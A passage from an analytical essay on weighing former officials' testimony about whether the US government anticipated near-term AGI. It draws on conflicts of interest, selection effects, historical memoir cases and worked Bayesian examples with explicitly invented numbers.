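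*Thirteen Days* also conceals part of the settlement. Kennedy had privately assured the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey if Moscow kept the arrangement secret, but the book denies that there was a bargain. Theodore Sorensen, who prepared the manuscript for publication, admitted at a 1989 conference in Moscow that Kennedy's diary had been explicit about the deal and that he had edited this out. Dobrynin reported to his ministry in October 1962 that Kennedy feared a written record could irreparably harm his political career.

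The memoir is more reliable about the president than about its author. On the tapes, John Kennedy repeatedly resists pressure to attack, much as his brother describes. The worst distortions concern the author's role and a concession that would have been awkward for him. This suggests treating the AGI accounts with extra caution wherever witnesses describe themselves as the only one present who understood the situation.

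### Richard Clarke and his memo

Richard Clarke's account of the months before September 2001 held up better, at least in part. Clarke ran counterterrorism on the NSC staff under Bill Clinton and stayed on under George W. Bush. In his book *Against All Enemies* and his testimony to the 9/11 Commission, both in March 2004, he said he had urgently warned the new administration about al-Qaeda and that it had moved too slowly.

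Clarke had not predicted the September 11 plot, but a dated memo supports his later account of what he had said. On 25 January 2001, five days after Bush took office, he wrote to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that "we urgently need" a review of al-Qaeda by the principals. The Commission found that the principals did not meet on the subject until 4 September, a week before the attacks.

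Clarke's description of what his superiors thought proved less reliable. He told the Commission that the Clinton administration had no higher priority than terrorism, whereas Bush's team considered it important but not urgent. The Commission concluded in its 2004 report that terrorism had not been the overriding national security concern under either president. Clarke knew exactly what he had written in January 2001, but his ranking of the two presidents' priorities was an interpretation, and he gave it while promoting a book in an election year.

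His case also shows that records from the time can mislead. In August 2002, while still working at the White House, Clarke told reporters that the Clinton administration had handed over no plan on al-Qaeda. When a commissioner confronted him with this in 2004, he explained that his superiors had asked him to stress the positive side of the Bush administration's record. Serving officials also have employers to please, so their public statements are a weaker check than private memos.

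Clarke made one admission against his own interest. When a commissioner asked whether there was the remotest chance that adopting all his January recommendations at once would have prevented the attacks, he said "No." His answer suggests that he was not chiefly interested in inflating his own importance.

Nobody has produced a memo about AGI like Clarke's. Buchanan's 2020 article similarly supports his claim about computing power, but no public document from 2021 or 2022 shows him, or anyone else in the White House, warning a principal to expect AGI by a particular year.

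### Who joined the AI companies, and when

Semafor's technology editor reported the first of these moves on 30 May 2025 in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), writing that Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra and that Buchanan was advising the company on safety and other issues.

Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, where she oversaw agreements that let the institute test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. She left in early February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reports that she joined Anthropic in March as head of beneficial deployments. Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's NSC staff, is Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security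 Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026).

Sunak's dates are firmer, because Britain publishes official advice on the jobs that former ministers take. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Sunak, Rishi* gives July 2024 as the date he left office and October 2025 as the date his posts at Anthropic and Microsoft became public. The American dates come mostly from press reports, so some show only that a job had begun by then.

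| Witness | Post | When it began | Account of government or AI | Given before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | Outside adviser to Anthropic; also advises other AI and cyber companies | By 30 May 2025 | Klein interview, 4 March 2025 | Apparently before |
| | | | ChinaTalk interview, late 2025; article with Ball, May 2026 | After |
| Tarun Chhabra | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | By 30 May 2025 | ChinaTalk interview | After |
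| Elizabeth Kelly | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic | March 2025 | None known on AGI timelines | Not applicable |
| Rishi Sunak | Paid senior adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft | Public in October 2025 | Tools and Weapons interview, May 2026 | After |
| Dean Ball | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | July 2026 | Interviews from August 2025; article with Buchanan, May 2026 | Before |
| James Baker | Strategist-in-residence, Anthropic | Announced May 2026 | Remarks on AI as he joined | At the time |

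A later job can still affect an account given before it began, since an official hoping for an offer has reason to please potential employers. But the official has to guess what they would like to hear, and may not know who the employer will be. Once the job begins, the official has colleagues, perhaps a salary, and confidential information to protect.

Klein said in March 2025 that no AI lab was paying Buchanan. If that was right, Buchanan began advising Anthropic within the next twelve weeks or so, and may already have been discussing it. His forecast doesn't seem to have shifted in the company's favour afterwards. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he saw no sign of AI progress slowing, but he gave no date for AGI. He argued that the chip controls made sense even without AGI, and said he would never advise a nation to "bank its entire future on superintelligence". If anything, he was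 more restrained than with Klein, although Schneider didn't press him for a date.

He disclosed the Anthropic work himself when a paper by the company came up. Earlier, he had said that a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic was probably the strongest technical signal of its time. That is a reasonable opinion, but anyone who stopped listening before the disclosure would not have known about his connection to the company.

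Chhabra's motives are harder to separate. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he discussed why America needs to stay ahead of China in AI. He had helped build the policy meant to secure that lead, and he now works for a company that has lobbied to keep it. Both credit for his old job and loyalty to his new one give him reason to defend the policy.

Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic. He told his story about the cabinet room to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and in it Amodei, who runs Anthropic, helped alert him to the risks. This version gives Sunak less credit, and the labs more, than the one two unnamed people gave Time before he took either job. Because the two versions came from different people, the difference doesn't show that the job changed his memory. But his modesty is weaker evidence of candour than it would be if he had no connection with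 Anthropic.

Baker could become an important witness. He led the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, from 2015 until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025. Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes his view that the United States has "a tight time window to adapt" to AI. That statement is about the future. If he later describes what the Pentagon expected, he will probably do so as an Anthropic employee.

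The same difficulty applies to former intelligence officials. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Buchanan named him as one of the intelligence leaders who understood the technology, so he is one of the few people who might know whether the CIA ever assessed AGI.

### The criticism and the replies

At a meeting in spring 2025, White House officials complained that Anthropic had hired Biden staff, according to one of Albergotti's sources. Anthropic declined to comment. David Sacks took up the complaint on X on 1 March 2026, two days after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to MRC Free Speech America, he was replying to a clip of Marc Andreessen describing the Biden administration's plans for AI. Sacks said that Andreessen's account was true and that the AI staff involved had gone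 straight from the White House to Anthropic.

Three officials did form ties with Anthropic within a few months. But Sacks gave no evidence in the post that any of them had said what Andreessen claims to have heard, and their ties to Anthropic don't make Andreessen's story any more or less accurate.

Dario Amodei has responded to criticism of the hiring by saying that every major AI company recruits policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic chooses people for their expertise and integrity. He pointed out that Anthropic's advisory council includes senior officials from Trump's first administration. This answers the charge of partisanship, but former officials on the company's payroll have the same reason to please it whatever their party, so they still aren't independent witnesses about AI.

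A more detailed criticism is about how Buchanan joined the White House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny brought him in under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. His research centre there got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements let large AI companies influence policy from the inside.

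Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

Buchanan published his argument about computing power in summer 2020, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have adopted it for the company's sake. It is still fair to ask why one foundation paid for so much of the research behind a government policy. The Examiner also confuses two policies, the 2022 controls on China and the January 2025 rule on chip sales around the world. Semafor called Buchanan a key architect of the 2025 rule, which is the one Trump rescinded.

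The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* attacks the article by Ball and Buchanan, which called for mandatory independent audits of AI developers' safety claims. The writer objects that the article's main evidence of danger was Anthropic's own announcement about its Mythos model, and that it disclosed Buchanan's tie to the company only in a parenthesis halfway through. Both complaints are fair. The writer also calls the article a corporate memo from Anthropic, partly because Ball's language resembled the company's, but a month later Ball announced that he was joining Anthropic's biggest rival.

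The critics also have motives. Sacks accused an Anthropic co-founder of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025) then called the idea that safety talk is a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for those who want AI to go faster, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

Britain tries to manage such conflicts before the job starts. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments told Sunak there was a "reasonable concern" that his role could be seen to offer the company unfair access to government. It found no sign that the job was a reward for anything he had done in office. He had met Amodei at the May 2023 roundtable but had no one-to-one meetings with the company, and he said Anthropic had approached him only after he stopped leading his party.

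The conditions barred Sunak from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, or advising the company on British contracts, for two years after he left office. They also required him to keep privileged information to himself. He told the committee he would give his fee to a charity he and his wife had founded, which weakens the financial motive. None of the conditions stopped him from talking about his time in office, and they were not meant to make his account of it neutral.

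### Admissions that cost the speaker something

American courts generally distrust second-hand statements, but they may admit one as a "statement against interest" if the person who made it can't testify and it was so damaging to them that no reasonable person would have said it without believing it. The rule covers harm such as losing money or going to prison. A former official on a podcast usually risks only embarrassment, so the same reasoning applies less strongly.

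Admissions are stronger evidence than boasts because their likelihood ratios are higher. In the earlier invented example, an adviser's claim that the president expected AGI soon had a ratio of only 2. If the adviser would say "we had no plan" with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false, the ratio is 20. A listener who started at even odds should then be about 95 per cent confident that there was no plan, even though most advisers in that position would have kept quiet about it.

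Some remarks only sound like admissions. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would change little about the chip controls "except to say I would have loved to do even more, even faster". This presents him as someone who was right but was held back by others. His more specific admissions about the controls, such as choosing the wrong technical measure in 2022, are a little more damaging to him.

Buchanan made the clearest admission when he told Klein that the White House had treated job losses as an intellectual exercise and had no plan for them. He said this under hostile questioning, before he is known to have worked for a lab, and it undercut the account he had come to give.

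Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for basically his whole time in the White House, AI tools were "not accessible on government computers, even on unclassified networks". Sullivan's admission that he seldom used them in office supports this. The lack of access is embarrassing for people who were setting AI policy, and Buchanan's work for an AI company gives him no obvious reason to invent it.

Ball spoke against his own interest in a different way when he said he had in some ways known more about the labs before he joined the government. Former officials are in demand because audiences assume they learned things that outsiders can't, and he was saying that on this subject he mostly hadn't. Sunak's regret that he didn't prepare the country for AI also reflects badly on him, but as an adviser to two AI companies he loses little by saying that the public should have heard more about their technology.

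All these admissions are about what officials did, had or knew. The most useful admission would be about what they expected, such as a senior official saying they regret telling the president that AGI was decades away. No former member of Biden's or Trump's staff has yet said this publicly.

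## Who speaks, and how far to believe them

An official who thought AGI was decades away probably spent little time on AI in government and probably isn't giving interviews about it now. That may be one reason no former official has publicly said they told a president not to worry. Taken together, the accounts can therefore be misleading even if every speaker is honest and remembers accurately. Who worked on AI, who talks about it after leaving, and whom hosts invite all add to this selection effect.

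### From the whole government to a podcast

Few people in government worked on AI in 2021, and some of those who did had chosen the subject because they already thought it would be enormous. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he was studying cyber operations around 2015 when he decided that AI was heading towards "something bigger". He said the group that arrived at the White House in 2021 was small, and that "not many people cared about AI" at the time.

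Buchanan said the administration hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 to work on AI across many agencies. That is still a tiny part of a federal civilian workforce of more than two million, and someone who joined in 2024 can't say from experience what colleagues believed in 2021.

Buchanan is open about how little of the government he saw. When Schneider asked whether the national security agencies were too rigid to make big changes with AI, he answered "as someone who's never worked in DOD or the IC" (the Defense Department and the intelligence community) and said he had no high-confidence view. Schneider was asking about the use of AI rather than expectations of AGI, but Buchanan's view of what those agencies expected must be limited in the same way.

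Some of the officials who worked on AI at the time are more likely to speak than others. Buchanan is a professor who is writing a book, and he says he gets "great joy" from explaining AI. He thinks he was promoted in the White House because he could explain it to people who had to "manage the entire world", such as Biden, Sullivan and Bruce Reed. That skill also makes him a good podcast guest. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, might know more about what intelligence officers expected. Buchanan called Nguyen one of the best civil servants he had worked with and said Nguyen had lost his job. Secrecy rules would still limit what Nguyen could say.

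People who disagreed with the AI specialists mostly appear in the specialists' own accounts. We know of Bill LaPlante's impatience with AI at the Pentagon from Horowitz, who was arguing against him. The colleague who teased "Professor Buchanan" about theory and practice is unnamed. Either might describe those meetings quite differently.

Hosts' choice of guests further limits which officials are heard. Buchanan mentioned that most of the 2021 group had already been on ChinaTalk, where Sullivan, Horowitz, Danzig and Clifford have also been interviewed. One programme is therefore the source of a large share of the public record. Horowitz's appearance shows that it doesn't exclude doubters, but the hosts of a programme about AI have little reason to invite an official who never thought about AGI.

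Guests may also adjust what they say to suit the audience. Buchanan told Schneider that understanding the technology still wins policy arguments, and Schneider replied that this was the answer ChinaTalk wanted to hear. Buchanan said, "Maybe I'm presenting too rosy a view to ChinaTalk," but maintained that this had been his experience.

Some invented numbers show how much these steps could matter. Suppose a government has 1,000 senior officials, of whom 80 expect near-term AGI.

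| Group | People | Expected near-term AGI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All senior officials | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Those who worked on AI | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Those of the 50 who are willing to talk after leaving | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Those of the 15 whom hosts invite | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Someone who listened to all ten interviews would hear eight believers and might conclude that most of the government expected AGI, when only about one official in twelve did. Nobody has lied or misremembered. Most of the distortion comes from drawing interviewees only from the AI staff, so inviting more doubters from that group would help only a little. Even if all 50 were interviewed, 60 per cent would be believers. A listener would need to hear from some of the other 950 officials, who may think they have nothing to say on the subject.

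### When ten people repeat one message

Klein opened his episode of The Ezra Klein Show by saying that "person after person, independent of each other", from AI labs and from government, had told him AGI was about to arrive. They may well have contacted him without coordinating, but Buchanan says the labs had been warning officials, so some of the people from government may have been repeating what the labs had told them. If a lab briefs nine officials, and the lab and all nine officials then call a journalist, the officials' calls may add little evidence about AGI beyond what the lab's call provided.

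The same thing can happen inside a government. If Buchanan explained AI to Biden, Sullivan and Reed, some of what those three believed came from him. Sullivan had other sources too, but his account and Buchanan's would not be fully independent.

The witnesses share different sources for different claims. For forecasts of when AGI will arrive, their shared source is mainly the labs. For claims about what the White House believed, it is more likely a handful of colleagues who sat in the same meetings and may have compared memories since. So a former official who is quite independent of the labs could still add little to what a colleague has already said about the White House.

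The philosopher Zach Barnett proposes asking, before hearing several people's opinions, whether you should expect them to agree. If you could have predicted with certainty that they would, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one person's, whether two people hold it or twenty.

By that test, former officials are only partly dependent on the labs. Sullivan heard from the lab heads and still refused to make a forecast. Ball had friends among the labs' researchers but doubted that anyone was especially close to what he called true AGI. Access to the labs therefore didn't guarantee that Buchanan would agree with them. His agreement is some further evidence for their view, though weaker than agreement from someone who had never spoken to them.

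Philosophers also disagree about whether an opinion that depends wholly on someone else's can add any evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks which experts a novice should trust, and rejects counting how many are on each side. *When experts disagree* (2006) agrees that counting is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. Such a principle could fail if the followers are good at choosing whom to follow. For example, an official's belief in the labs' claims would be much stronger evidence of the labs' credibility if the official had also heard their critics and was able to judge between them than if the official had heard only the labs.

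### Rules from research on spies and decision-makers

Researchers who study secretive institutions have had to work with this kind of testimony for decades. In his 2001 article *Spies as Informants*, Davies explains how he handled interviews with 13 former officers of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. He considered whether an informant had seen something first-hand, how good their access was, and how accurate their other recollections were when he could check them.

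These tests can give different results for different claims by the same person. Buchanan has first-hand knowledge of what he told Biden but not of what generals said to each other. His 2020 article supports what he now says about the importance of computing power, so his record on that subject is good. On access, Davies would usually trust the head of an MI6 station over a junior officer about how the station was organised. By the same reasoning, Sullivan is a better witness than Buchanan to what principals concluded among themselves, but the staff who drafted the chip controls may know more than Sullivan about why a particular clause was included.

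When Davies had only interviews as evidence, he added nothing to his history without at least two independent ones. He borrowed this rule from Nicholas Eftimiades, who studied Chinese intelligence. The reasoning comes from information theory. If you send the same message down two noisy lines, each line adds its own errors, so whatever comes out of both is probably in the message.

The rule works only if the errors are independent. Two members of the 2021 group might both overestimate how many colleagues shared their views, because both spent their days with the colleagues who did. Their accounts would then match, and a reader could take their shared mistake for confirmation.

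Davies found his informants partly by asking each one to recommend others. He had little choice, because there is no public list of spies. In a study of AGI policy, this method would probably lead from Buchanan to Chhabra to Khan and miss the budget office. Some of his other habits would be easier to copy. A podcast host usually talks to a guest only once, but Davies, where he could, went back to people when later interviews raised new questions and sent them transcripts to correct.

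When interviews and written records conflicted, Davies generally followed the records, but he didn't think they were complete. He notes that minutes often leave out the argument and record only what the committee could agree on. Richard Crossman, a former British cabinet minister, disputed the accuracy of state papers several times in his memoirs. Minutes of Biden's principals' meetings could likewise omit AGI even if someone had raised it and lost the argument.

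When witnesses disagreed on an important point and no document could settle it, Davies adopted the majority view if there was a clear one and recorded the doubt in his notes. That would be a poor rule for the AGI accounts, because the selection effect has already influenced who is in the majority. When there was no consensus, he reported the uncertainty in the main text, and that practice suits the AGI accounts better.

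The order of interviews can matter too. For process tracing, which means reconstructing the steps that led to an outcome, *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, 2024) recommends interviewing in the order of events where possible. It describes Kaplan's study of how Colombian communities protected themselves from armed groups. Kaplan interviewed organised civilians before former combatants, so he knew what to ask the combatants about and could more easily notice what they left out.

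Someone investigating the AGI accounts could start with the lab employees who briefed the White House, then question the officials they briefed, the principals those officials advised, and finally staff in the departments that would have had to carry out a plan. If a lab employee remembers giving a stark warning in 2023 and two officials remember hearing it, but no principal does, the investigator has learned roughly where the warning stopped. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo add that people who were close to events but not directly involved are sometimes more willing to talk frankly. In Washington, these might include note-takers and agency lawyers.

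### How much one more account is worth

A listener can use likelihood ratios to combine these problems, at least roughly. Suppose the listener starts by giving a 30 per cent chance to the claim that principals broadly planned for near-term AGI. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A former official then says that principals did plan for near-term AGI. The listener puts the probability of hearing this account at 0.9 if the claim is true, and at 0.7 if only a small group believed AGI was near. The second number is high because members of that small group would still be the people most likely to appear on podcasts, and they might sincerely generalise from their own meetings to the whole government.

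The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.29. A probability of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying these by the ratio gives odds of 27 to 49, so the listener's probability rises only slightly, to about 36 per cent.

If two more officials give the same account and all three are independent, the listener can multiply by the ratio three times, which gives about 48 per cent. Ten independent accounts would give about 84 per cent. If the officials are all repeating what they heard from one colleague, the probability stays at about 36 per cent, however many of them there are.

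The result depends heavily on the 0.7. People outside the AI staff, such as former budget officials, would be much less likely to say this if only a small group had believed it. If the accounts came from them, lowering that probability to 0.3 and changing nothing else would raise the ratio to 3.

| What the listener hears | Probability of 0.7 if only a small group believed | Probability of 0.3 if only a small group believed |
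|---|---|---|
| One account | 36% | 56% |
| Three independent accounts | 48% | 92% |
| Three accounts from one source | 36% | 56% |

One account from a budget official would therefore support the claim more than three independent accounts from AI advisers. The table also shows that the common-source problem matters most when the accounts are strong, where independence changes the estimate by 36 percentage points. When they are weak, it changes the estimate by only 12 points, so a listener needn't spend long deciding exactly how dependent the witnesses are.

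Suppose the listener, still starting at 30 per cent, hears an admission that the government had no plan for some major consequence of AGI. The probability of hearing this is 0.1 if principals broadly planned for AGI and 0.4 if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore a quarter, and the listener's probability falls to about 10 per cent. If the three independent accounts from AI advisers had already raised it to 48 per cent, the admission would lower it to about 19. It would take six independent accounts from advisers to outweigh the admission.

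The 0.1 is debatable, because Buchanan's admission was about jobs, and a government could plan carefully for the military effects of AGI while leaving jobs to Congress. A listener who found this plausible might use 0.2 instead and end up at about 18 per cent rather than 10. Even then, the admission would change the listener's estimate more than a favourable account from an AI adviser would.

### When a few witnesses are the right ones

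The best reply to these doubts is that very few people handled AI at the top of government, so those few may be the right witnesses. Interviewing a random sample of federal employees would be a poor way to learn why Biden restricted chip sales, because most of them would know nothing about it.

Research on interviewing supports this reply. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues that researchers tracing how a decision came about should choose interviewees deliberately, not at random. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo agree, and they criticise the idea that more interviews always make better research. In 2021 the journal *Gender & Society* began warning authors that it would look carefully at papers based only on interviews if they had fewer than 35. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo think relevance matters more than numbers for reconstructing a single decision, because a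 researcher could interview a huge number of people and still miss the handful who made it.

Selection is largely not a worry for the chip controls, because Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire, Collins and Sullivan were central to the decision. If they all said separately that they had expected AGI by 2030, that would be good evidence of why the policy existed, and officials who had never heard of the plan couldn't contradict them.

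The reply works less well for broader claims. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo accept that representativeness matters when a researcher wants to know about average opinion, and "the government expected AGI" is partly a claim about average opinion. They also point out that once several people from the same group have given similar accounts, another adds little. A fourth or fifth interview with a member of the 2021 group would probably be less useful than a first interview with someone at the Labor Department.

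An impressive title also doesn't guarantee that someone was one of the few. Dobrynin was the Soviet ambassador during the missile crisis, but he took no part in Moscow's highest-level discussions about putting missiles in Cuba, and he learned about the missiles only after the Americans had discovered them.

The best people to ask whether principals planned for near-term AGI are the principals themselves. Sullivan has talked about the subject at length. The former secretaries of defense, commerce, labor and the treasury are the obvious people to ask next, because their departments would have had to carry out much of any plan. An interviewer could ask them whether AGI ever came up in a meeting they chaired, and whether anyone changed a budget because of it.
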